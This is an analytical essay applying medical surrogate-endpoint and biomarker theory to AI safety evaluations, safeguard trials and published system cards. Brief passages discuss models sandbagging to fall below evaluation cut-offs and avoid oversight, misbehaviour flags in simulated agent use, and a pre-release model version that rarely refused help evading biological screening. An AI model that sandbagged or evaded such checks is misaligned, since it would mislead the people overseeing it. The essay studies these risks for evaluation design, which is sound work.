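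Copying models doesn't remove the fourfold penalty, because the developer still has to compare one half of her models with the other. But extra runs cost little, and she can compare many safeguards on the same models.

Tests that take little effort to run also make it easy to find false markers. Novacescu and colleagues calculated 16 interaction tests from published trials and noted that, even if no marker was predictive, an average of about 0.8 tests would reach the usual significance cut-off by chance. At the same cut-off, a developer who tried 100 benchmarks as markers could expect about five to look predictive by chance. The developer should choose one benchmark in advance, or confirm a promising one on models not used to find it.

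The effect of a safeguard applied during training is harder to isolate, because the developer has to train two versions of the model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares training a model to refuse dangerous requests with training it to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. OpenAI trained two versions of a model that were intended to differ only in this respect. It also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which were trained in the two ways but also differed in design, training data and general ability. The two comparisons gave broadly similar results, but only the matched pair isolates the effect of the safety training.

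The main limit of testing a safeguard on a copied model is that this measures the safeguard's effect on test behaviour, not on real-world harm. The developer can keep the test questions the same, but real attackers respond to a filter by rephrasing their requests, giving up or switching to another model. If people who seek out the strongest models are also the most persistent, a filter that looks especially useful on those models in a test could be less useful in practice.

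Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023), in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, explain that applying a randomised trial's result to other patients requires a further assumption. Similarly, a developer who tests a filter on 20 available models has to assume that it will work about as well on the next one.

### Studies that combine capability and safeguards

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have formally tested whether a dangerous-capability score predicts how much a safeguard helps. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include some of the parts such a test would need.

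The closest study is on filtering training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of many sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with and without medical text. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because models this small would show too little dangerous ability to measure. They tried removing whole documents and removing only the medical words and phrases within them.

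Researchers measured how well each model predicted medical text, then worked out how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest model, removing words and phrases was like cutting the computing power for training by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

Filtered models improved more slowly at medicine than unfiltered ones as training computing power grew. On a logarithmic scale, that difference in slope is the interaction term *b*<sub>3</sub>, with computing power in place of *M*. But Rathi and Radford present it as a trend in their graphs, not as a test of a marker. A model's size is only a rough guide to its dangerous capabilities, and their largest model is very small by current standards.

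Medical exams were given only to the 1.8-billion-parameter models, because smaller ones did too badly even without filtering. This points to a general problem with measuring an interaction by subtracting one model's drop in score from another's. Suppose filtering reduces every model to guessing, which scores 25% on a four-option exam. A strong model might fall from 60% to 25%, while a weak one falls from 26% to 25%. The interaction is 34 points, but it only shows that the weak model was already close to guessing. A more useful study would compare models that all have a fair amount of the capability before filtering.

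*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) has a similar difficulty. It compares Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, and finds that the gap in effective dangerous capability widens as models get larger. It calculates effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions about related subjects.

Multiplying capability by willingness can widen the gap by itself. If safeguards cut willingness from 90% to 10% in every model, the product falls from 27% to 3% for a model with a capability score of 30%, and from 72% to 8% for one with a score of 80%. The gap is 24 points for the weaker model and 64 for the stronger one, although the safeguards reduce willingness equally in both. The finding is still relevant to where safeguards prevent the most harm, but it isn't evidence that they work better on large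 models. The researchers caution that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison, on a subject closer to the real danger. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data without text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Because every model was the same size, the study shows that filtering worked on this kind of model, but it doesn't show whether filtering would work better on a more capable one.

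Models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information could still use that information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering may therefore help less on models that can look things up. As a 
predictive marker, a model's access to tools might tell a developer more than its measured knowledge.

The type of harm may also matter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), filtering training data may prevent complex harms, such as help with weapons, better than simple ones, such as offensive text. That evidence comes from separate studies, which may differ in other ways. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. It also lists the effect of model size as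 an open question.

One safeguard can also change how well another works. Rathi and Radford gave their largest models identical training to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical words refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the model trained without medical documents also refused many ordinary requests. A developer deciding where to use refusal training might therefore want to know how each model's data was filtered. Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. Filtering was harder to undo, and its advantage grew with model size. This looks like a quantitative interaction, in which size affects how much better filtering holds up but not which method holds up better.

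Other studies test models only with their safeguards in place. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 commercial models' knowledge of chemical and biological dangers, their resistance to persistent harmful requests, and how usable their answers were when they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed a lot in resistance, so a knowledge score is a poor guide to how a released model behaves. But without unprotected versions for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that behaviour is due to the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards' effectiveness varies greatly between developers and types of request, and the same limitation applies to that finding.

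As with AgentHarm, a low harm rate may also partly reflect a lack of ability. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of the harm that coding agents do while working on a project, gives a harm rate of 72.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 79.6% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. But the older model failed to find a workable approach 26.1% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the newer one. Comparing results with and without a safeguard would help show how much of the older model's lower harm rate was due to such failures.

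A virology filter plausibly does the most good on models that know the most virology, but this still needs testing. PD-L1, a protein that some tumours use to protect themselves from the immune system, seemed an equally plausible marker to cancer researchers. Several drugs block this defence, so doctors expected them to work best on tumours with a lot of PD-L1, and regulators and trial designers adopted the marker early. Novacescu and colleagues found that in bladder cancer it did not consistently separate patients who benefited from those who didn't, and that different laboratory tests classified the same tumours differently. AI evaluators could easily run into both problems, since they have many virology tests and no agreed cut-off.

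### When the patient is a user

A safeguard may also work better against some users than others. Suppose researchers recruit novices and trained biologists and randomly assign each person to the internet alone, an unfiltered model or a filtered one. The invented figures show how many complete a harmless laboratory task.

| Users | Internet only | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
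| Novices | 12% | 30% | 15% |
| Trained biologists | 77% | 80% | 78% |

The filter reduces success by 15 points among novices and by 2 among biologists. It halves the novices' success rate and hardly changes the biologists', so training is predictive here whether researchers measure the filter's effect as a difference or a ratio.

The model gave novices 18 points of uplift over the internet-only group and gave biologists 3. The filter removed most of the uplift in both groups, but it had less effect on biologists because they had less uplift to remove. A filter can't remove more than the uplift unless it leaves people worse off than having no model at all, so researchers should look for uplift before they pay for a trial of this kind. Active Site found no clear uplift in the laboratory from mid-2025 models, so a trial of a filter on those models would probably have been inconclusive for everyone.

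Researchers can't copy a person as they can a model, and someone who has done the task once will be better at it the second time. Researchers would therefore need different people in each group and the full sample size required to test for an interaction. No such trial appears to have been published.

Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its misuse filters, but that choice depends mainly on whether a person is likely to do harm, not on how much the filter would reduce their success. A filter might hinder a biologist with a legitimate project as much as one planning an attack, so a developer would need separate evidence about their intentions.

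## Using an evaluation score in place of harm

To learn whether a safeguard works, for any model or user, a developer needs a measure of harm. The invented examples of a misuse filter used the number of novices who completed a laboratory task, but developers rarely have that number. They usually have evaluation scores from before and after the safeguard, and they treat a lower score afterward as a sign of less harm.

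An evaluation score used in place of a measure of harm is a **surrogate endpoint**. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group describes a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Researchers expect it to predict clinical benefit, though it does not measure that benefit itself.

None of the three purposes covers this use. A predictive evaluation comes closest because it also involves a safeguard, but it helps a developer decide where to use the safeguard rather than judge whether it worked.

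The BEST glossary lists surrogate endpoints under response biomarkers. A developer who takes a lower virology score as evidence that a safeguard changed the model is using the score as a response biomarker. If the developer also concludes from the score that novices using the model will now do less harm, the score is being used as a surrogate endpoint.

### Three grades of evidence

The glossary grades surrogate endpoints by how well researchers have shown that they predict the outcome.

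| Grade | Evidence | Approval it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still evaluating it | None yet | Any newly proposed marker |
| Reasonably likely | A strong biological or epidemiological rationale, but too little clinical data | Accelerated approval, with a later trial to confirm the benefit | Tumour shrinkage, for survival in some cancers |
| Validated | A clear mechanism and, in most cases, several randomised trials in which the effect on the marker predicted the effect on the outcome | Full approval | Lower blood pressure, for strokes |

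Similar markers can differ in how well established they are as surrogates. Antibodies against hepatitis B are a validated surrogate for protection from that disease, while antibodies against pneumococcal bacteria are only reasonably likely to predict protection from pneumonia. SecureBio modelled its "correlates of uplift" on vaccine markers like these. An evaluation score might similarly be a good surrogate for one AI threat and a poor one for another.

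A marker needs less trial evidence when it is the disease itself or a direct step towards the disease. For example, doctors consider hepatitis C cured if they find no virus in the blood 12 weeks after treatment. They accept this measure because patients without the virus did better in many long-term studies, although those studies were not randomised.

### The heart drugs that improved the marker

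After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats that come too early. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats pump too little blood, because the heart has not had time to fill, and that they can develop into a fatal rhythm. Having more than ten an hour strongly predicts sudden death, so drugs that suppress them seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three such drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Doctors first gave the drugs to every patient and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an account of the trial's design. Treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate endpoint in every patient whom the researchers then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

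By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 people recruited had reached that stage. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |
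| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |

For every 22 patients who took one of these drugs, about one extra patient died. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

The researchers continued with moricizine alone but again stopped the trial early, because too many patients died in their first 14 days on the drug. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that in the longer phase, 49 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, compared with 42 on placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

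These results are compatible with the earlier finding that patients with more extra beats die more often. Damaged heart muscle might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the damage in place. The drugs must also have done harm, since patients on placebo did better. A correlation across patients therefore doesn't show that changing the marker will change the outcome.

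The trial does not justify rejecting every surrogate, since lowering blood pressure does prevent strokes. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that even within cardiology doctors applied the result too broadly, to patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose that, across 20 models without safeguards, each extra 10 points on the virology test goes with 4 more novices in 100 completing a laboratory task. A developer whose safeguard cuts a model's score from 45% to 20% might expect 10 fewer successes per 100 novices. That estimate might be about right if she had removed virology from the training data. But if she had trained the model to answer exam-style questions wrongly, the model might help novices as much as before. The safeguard could even increase harm if she released the model more widely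 because of the lower score.

A more accurate test would not remove the problem. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider using AI predictions of heart failure as surrogate endpoints. They stress that a strong association with the outcome is far from enough, because a surrogate must also capture how the treatment works. Nobody can check whether it does from the surrogate alone. Where this is doubtful, they use a small number of observed outcomes to correct the estimated treatment effect.

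### Comparing changes instead of models

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the medical theory to AI products. Companies often improve a product by changing its prompt or underlying model. Before releasing a change, they can run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares the results. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company can skip that test and rely on an evaluation score.

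A company can use an evaluation score in place of harm if the score has **trial-level surrogacy**, meaning that a change's effect on the score predicts its effect on harm. To check this, the company needs to know both effects for many past changes of the same kind. Each change is one data point, just as each drug trial is one data point when researchers validate a medical surrogate.

Schultzberg distinguishes this from three other claims about an evaluation's validity. The last column of the table applies each claim to the virology test.

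| Claim | What the evaluator compares | Virology example |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Single answers | The AI grader marks each answer as a virologist would |
| Cross-system | Models | Models with higher scores give novices more help |
| Unit-level | Users within one trial | A filter affects a novice's success only through the quality of the answers she gets |
| Trial-level | Changes, such as safeguards | Safeguards that lower the score more also prevent more successes |

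Most validation of AI evaluations concerns single answers or whole models. For instance, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula for predicting uplift from benchmark scores, which is a claim about how the two relate across systems. The formula might be good enough to diagnose a new model and still mislead a developer about a safeguard.

Unit-level evidence is not enough either. In one of Schultzberg's mathematical examples, every change affects the outcome only through the score, but higher scores improve the outcome for half of the changes and worsen it for the other half. The company therefore could not use the amount a new change raised the score to judge whether the change helped.

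The past changes also have to be alike. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes, and within each group the score is unrelated to the outcome. One group does better on both measures, so pooling them gives a squared correlation of 0.81. A developer could make this error by pooling data filters with small prompt adjustments.

### Correcting for noise

Measurement error can also make a good surrogate look bad. Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent whose score is the share of its replies that correctly resolve a problem under company policy. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is resolved without a member of staff or a second contact within seven days.

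Suppose the true effects of past changes on the score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1. Then 4/5, or 0.8, of the variation that the company observes is real. For the outcome, the true variance and the error are both 0.09, so half of the variation is real. If the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, the company will observe about

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The company would conclude that the score explains about a quarter of the variation in outcomes, when it explains 60%. Schultzberg corrects this by subtracting the known error variances before calculating the correlation. Dividing 0.24 by 0.8 × 0.5 also gives 60%.

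The correction assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome. They might be related if the company calculated both from the same conversations. In a simulation where the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected figure averaged 0.98, although the true value was still 0.6. Evaluators should therefore use separate sets of conversations to measure a safeguard's effect on the score and its effect on harm.

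The correction also can't fix a biased grader. If an AI grader is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version than from the old one, a real improvement of 2 points can appear as a decline of 0.25 points. Safeguards often change how a model writes, so a grader could easily treat the two versions differently. Running more questions would only make the wrong result more precise. To detect the bias, people would have to label a sample of answers from both versions.

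Even with a fairly strong surrogate, the company can make only a few decisions without an A/B test. Suppose the true squared correlation is 0.6, and the company releases a change based on its score alone only when the chance that the change fails to help is at most 10%. It could then release 14% of changes and reject 6%, but would have to run A/B tests on the other 80%.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real experiments by Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The corrected squared correlation was 0.023. To meet the 10% limit, a new headline would have needed to beat the old one by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the method sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

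The ratings may have been uninformative because the AI was rating clarity, and a headline that explains everything may give people less reason to click. This is more likely than noise to be the main reason, since about 93% of the variation in the ratings was real. The experiments changed headlines, not AI systems, so they provide little evidence about how good AI evaluations are as surrogates. They do show that the method can rule out a score that is precise but uninformative.

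### Why some decisions need random audits

Once a company starts acting on a score, it loses the evidence that the score still works. It no longer runs A/B tests on changes with very good scores, so it never finds out whether any of them are harmful.

Schultzberg simulated a company whose release rule was meant to ensure that at most 10% of released changes were harmful or useless. Partway through, large score gains became associated with worse outcomes, as might happen if staff learned to tailor changes to the grader. The share of bad releases rose to 31%. The company was still running A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but those tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

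The remedy is a random audit. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would have released based on their scores alone, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations. The selection has to be random because staff who choose which changes to check may look in the wrong place or avoid changes that would embarrass them.

The hypothetical diagnostic statement for the virology test has the same weakness. Only models that score above 21% go to a human trial. If later models began to sandbag, their scores could fall below the cut-off, and nobody would run the trials that might expose them.

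A developer could audit this rule by running trials on a random sample of low-scoring models. But if 30% of those models were actually capable, she would need to audit nine to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At two trials a year, that would take four and a half years.

Audits are more practical for a misuse filter, which makes far more decisions. Staff usually look at the conversations a filter flags, but they should also review a random sample of those it lets through. If they review 10,000 and find no serious misuse, the rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, which could still mean 300 cases in a million conversations. Developers could find rare misuse sooner by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily, as long as every conversation has a known chance of selection and they adjust the estimate for it.

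### What carries over to catastrophic harm

Schultzberg's method requires measured outcomes from many changes, which aren't available for catastrophic misuse. Suppose a safeguard would halve the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.5%, the surveyed specialists' higher estimate, to 0.75%. Researchers would have to follow more than 4,000 worlds with the safeguard and as many without it for a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

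Therefore, no evaluation score can be validated as a surrogate for catastrophe the way blood pressure has been for strokes. But a developer can check a score against an intermediate outcome.

A related idea in medicine is the **intermediate clinical endpoint**, an outcome that matters to patients and that researchers can measure earlier than death or irreversible illness. One example is how much exercise a patient with heart failure can tolerate. This directly measures what the patient can do, unlike a blood marker. The table lists some possible equivalents for AI.

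| Intermediate outcome | Can researchers randomise the safeguard? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' success at a harmless laboratory task | Yes | Whether attackers would get materials or switch to another model |
| Time that skilled testers need to get dangerous advice past the safeguard | Yes | Whether the advice would help anyone |
| Success at breaking into a realistic copy of a company's network | Yes | How real defenders would respond |
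| Confirmed misuse of the developer's service | Partly, by giving some accounts a stricter filter than the current one | Misuse that staff don't detect |

Breaking into the copied network is probably the outcome closest to the harm it represents, because it takes much the same steps as a real attack. Cyber evaluations may therefore deserve a higher grade as surrogates than biological ones. For biology, laboratory success is the best surrogate of these outcomes.

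If a harm involves people, the intermediate outcome should involve them too. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study of AI models that help patients work out what is wrong with them. The models identified the condition 95% of the time from complete descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% with questions from patients and to 64% when the conversation had several turns. When real patients used the models and made the final decision, accuracy was 34%, no better than among people without a model.

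A better benchmark could capture the fall from 95% to 64%, because that fall occurs in the conversation itself. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which researchers can learn only by observing people. The exact split may not hold elsewhere, and it describes accuracy at one point, not the effect of a change. But if users already ignore or misuse much of a model's advice, a safeguard that makes its answers worse could have little effect on what they achieve.

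Even with a good intermediate outcome, trial-level surrogacy needs data on many safeguards. In Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of companies with records of 100 past changes got a rule that made more errors than it was supposed to. Biology has one large published laboratory trial, and it didn't compare safeguards. Researchers could build records much faster for computer-based tasks, including attacks on copied networks.

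For now, most drops in evaluation scores are candidate surrogates for reduced harm. There is a stronger case for calling a drop a "reasonably likely" surrogate, the second grade, when it comes from filtering training data, because a model that never learned something should be less able to teach it. That case is weaker if the model can search the internet.

### Provisional acceptance of a safeguard

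Medical regulators often have to act before a surrogate has been validated. Under **accelerated approval**, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, provided the drug offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company then has to run a trial that measures the clinical benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the company fails to confirm that benefit.

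The FDA's record with surrogates is mixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo, cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA checked surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease because it slightly raised the level of a muscle protein, and later approved three similar drugs on the same basis. According to the memo, no completed study has confirmed that patients benefit.

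The memo points out that companies have little reason to run studies that could discredit the surrogate behind their own product. AI developers have the same conflict of interest. A developer that accepts a safeguard provisionally should therefore publish the date of the confirming study, the result that would count as failure, and what it will do if the safeguard fails. An outside body should decide whether the safeguard has passed.

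Restricting access could give developers a reason to finish the study. After the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 based on a doubtful surrogate, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited its coverage to patients in randomised trials that measured meaningful outcomes. A developer could likewise offer a model only to vetted users until a trial shows that the model's filter reduces novices' success.

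The evidence needed for a safeguard should depend on what the developer will do because of it. If she adds a filter to a model that people already use, a promising fall in the score may be enough, because a useless filter mostly costs money and blocks some legitimate questions. If she releases a more dangerous model because the filter lowered its score, a useless filter exposes the public to the full danger. Patients who take a drug with accelerated approval accept its uncertain benefits for the sake of their own health, but most people whom a dangerous model could harm have no say in its release. The confirming study should therefore be done before the developer releases such a model, especially if anyone will be able to download it.

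## Sorting a published safety report by purpose, and the rival classifications

Developers usually publish their case for releasing a model, including the tests of its safeguards, in a system card. Anthropic published its *System card* for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The executive summary puts most results next to the decisions they inform, so a reader can tell what Anthropic used them for.

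### Eight uses of test results in one summary

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under its Responsible Scaling Policy and a related document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, which concerns making known kinds of weapons, and CB-2, which concerns making new kinds.

In the table, "validation missing" means missing from the summary. The body of the card may supply some of it.

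| Test | Decision | Purpose | Validation shown | Validation missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, known weapons (CB-1) | Treat the model as capable and add the safeguards used on Claude Fable 5 | Diagnostic | Results close to those of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Error rates, measured against human trials |
| Biology, new weapons (CB-2) | Treat the model as below the threshold | Diagnostic | No improvement on several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 | The result that would have crossed the threshold |
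| AI research | Treat the model as below the threshold | Diagnostic | Internal measures show no sustained doubling of pace due to AI, and outside tests agree | The measures' margin of error |
| Cyber skills | Keep the safeguard policy of Claude Opus 5 | Diagnostic | Scores at least as high as those of Mythos 5.1, but no sign of novel offensive abilities | The chance that these tests would reveal such abilities |
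| Cyber skills, used again | Widen the margin against jailbreaks for now | Predictive (stretched) | The same scores | Evidence that a wider margin prevents more harm on stronger models |
| Search for jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards | Release the model with these safeguards | Diagnostic | No critical jailbreak found | The number of independent attempts, and how often they defeat a weak safeguard |
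| Simulated influence campaign | None stated | None | Comparison with two earlier models | A decision to validate the test for |
| Risk from misalignment | Treat the risk of catastrophe as low | Prognostic (stretched) | Arguments in an earlier report | A record of how earlier forecasts turned out |

Five of the eight uses are diagnostic, one is prognostic and one is predictive. The eighth, the influence campaign, fits none of the three. Anthropic ran it on a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, which was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The company may want the result as a baseline for later models, but the summary doesn't mention a decision that depends on it.

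Some other results in the summary describe the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests. It also rarely refused harmless requests in ordinary conversation. Of the biomarker types, the number of harmless requests refused is closest to a safety biomarker.

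Anthropic used the cyber scores to judge what Opus 5.5 can do, and it also gave those capabilities as its reason for a wider margin against jailbreaks. Widening the margin is a choice about where to use more of a safeguard, so it calls for predictive evidence. The choice is sensible if a wider margin stops the same share of attacks on every model, because each attack it stops on a stronger model would probably have done more harm. But capability scores can't show whether the share is the same.

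Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The claim that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is a forecast, and the summary refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) for the reasoning. Many of the report's main claims are about the present, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These claims support a forecast only if later models resemble the ones Anthropic studied. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

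On September 1, in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its forecast of this risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. However, neither term comes with a number, so nobody can check the forecast's calibration.

Both biology findings depend on the resemblance between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Relying on this resemblance saves work, since Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5.1 only three weeks earlier. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it would probably be wrong about Opus 5.5 in the same way, so the two findings provide little more evidence than one would.

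Comparisons over a longer period are harder still, because Anthropic also changes its thresholds. The August report includes new versions of the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. A model below the old threshold and a successor below the new one have not necessarily passed the same test. Similarly, American guidelines lowered the cut-off for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017, and millions more people had the condition by definition. A system card should therefore give the date of the threshold as well as the result.

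### One exercise, several possible verdicts

CB-2 is the hardest of these diagnoses because it concerns help for experts. Anthropic's next card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, describes an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 on one of two research scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passages that contain these details.

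| Finding | Does it suggest the capability is present? |
|---|---|
| No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | No |
| Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it | Yes |
| The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers of only shallow relevance | No |

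If a working day is eight hours and participants used all 16 hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work 7.5 times as fast. A reader might conclude from that number alone that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, but would conclude from feasibility alone that it was nowhere near. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed it. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know how high the number would have had to be to change that decision.

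This is a serious omission for a diagnostic evaluation, because unless Anthropic chooses the deciding measure and its cut-off in advance, it can pick whichever measure fits its general impression of the model. The two findings in favour of the capability are also opinions about how the work would have gone without the model, and virologists badly overestimated how well novices would do in Active Site's trial. If some of the expert teams worked without the model, Anthropic could measure this instead of relying on estimates.

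Mowshowitz also doubts that the exercise would reveal a sudden jump in capability before it happened, which is a complaint about prognosis. A sound diagnostic exercise could easily fail in this way, and correcting the cut-off wouldn't help. To address this complaint, Anthropic would need to publish forecasts for its next models and compare them with the results.

The two disagree about AI research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which came out days before the release, ranges from below a doubling, the threshold, to above it, so the result is indeterminate. When biology results were indeterminate, developers generally added safeguards as if the capability were present. For AI research, Anthropic treated the threshold as unmet, and Mowshowitz objects. The company may have good reasons to use a stricter standard of proof for AI research, but it should state them, because the choice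 of standard decided the outcome.

### Tests grouped by threshold

OpenAI already groups its tests roughly by purpose. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one heading for evaluations used to assess High biological capabilities and another for those used to assess Critical ones. The cyber tests inform the Critical threshold, and the AI self-improvement tests inform the High threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the resulting ratings for the card's two models.

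| Risk | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

All the headings that name a threshold are diagnostic. Each of the three areas also has a group called "additional informational assessments", which has no threshold. These tests could be early versions of future diagnostic tests, or a source of data for forecasts. OpenAI could label each test with its intended use, or as exploratory if it has none yet.

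The earlier card for GPT-6 Astra has a clearer example of prognosis, though it concerns behaviour rather than capability. To forecast misaligned behaviour, OpenAI simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can validate this forecast better than most forecasts, because it monitors Astra's real use inside the company and can count the flags. If the simulation predicts well, Astra's real rate should also be about half of Sol's on similar work.

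The same card describes a decision that needs predictive evidence. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company flagged as potentially high risk. The flag is the marker and the stricter refusals are the treatment. To justify the policy fully, OpenAI would have to show that stricter refusals prevent more harm among flagged users than among others. It would also need to know how many flagged users are legitimate researchers.

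Outside testers have come closer to the comparison that such evidence requires. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers asked several versions of one model for help with evading biological screening. Some versions had all the protections in the released product, one lacked the separate filters for biology, and one lacked both those filters and the model's own safety training for biology.

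The fully protected versions refused every time. But an early version without the filters rarely refused, and did so less often than a similar version of the older GPT-6 Astra. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness in the model itself, and an attacker who got past the filters would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters.

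SecureBio's comparison shows what each layer of protection does on one model, but finding out whether the filters do more on models with higher biology scores would take several models. If SecureBio repeated the comparison on each new model it tests, the results would gradually add up to a predictive study.

### The same tests under other labels

Purpose is only one way to sort evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, classifies biology evaluations by domain and by method (benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies). Jin and colleagues instead use the three stages of misuse that FUSE measures: knowledge, defence against persistent harmful requests, and harm, meaning how usable a model's answers are once it complies.

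The table applies these labels to five of Anthropic's tests, along with a description of what the company tested.

| Test | Purpose | Method | What Anthropic tested | FUSE stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exercise in biology | Diagnostic | Closest to a controlled study, but with an estimated comparison | People using the model | None, since FUSE assumes a non-expert attacker |
| Cyber skills | Diagnostic and predictive | Mostly benchmarks | What the model can do | Knowledge, in part |
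| Search for jailbreaks | Diagnostic | Red-team exercise | The model with its safeguards | Defence |
| Pace of AI research | Diagnostic | None of the three | A company using its models | None |
| Simulated influence campaign | None stated | Benchmark | A version with less safety training | None, since FUSE leaves out long autonomous tasks |

The Forum's labels are the best of these for finding gaps in coverage. Its four domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and automated processes. It divides hazardous knowledge into six steps: having the idea for a weapon, designing it, acquiring materials, building it, releasing it and amplifying the effects. A developer using these labels might find that it has ten tests about building a weapon and none about acquiring the materials. Sorting the same tests by purpose could hide that gap, because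 all ten might be diagnostic.

The Forum's brief also lists 18 public evaluations, or reports on them, from 2023 and 2024. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies, with six of the 18 using two methods. The Forum says that evaluations vary widely in purpose, but its list has no column for purpose, so a reader can't tell whether developers used benchmark scores to clear a model for release or to forecast what the next one could do.

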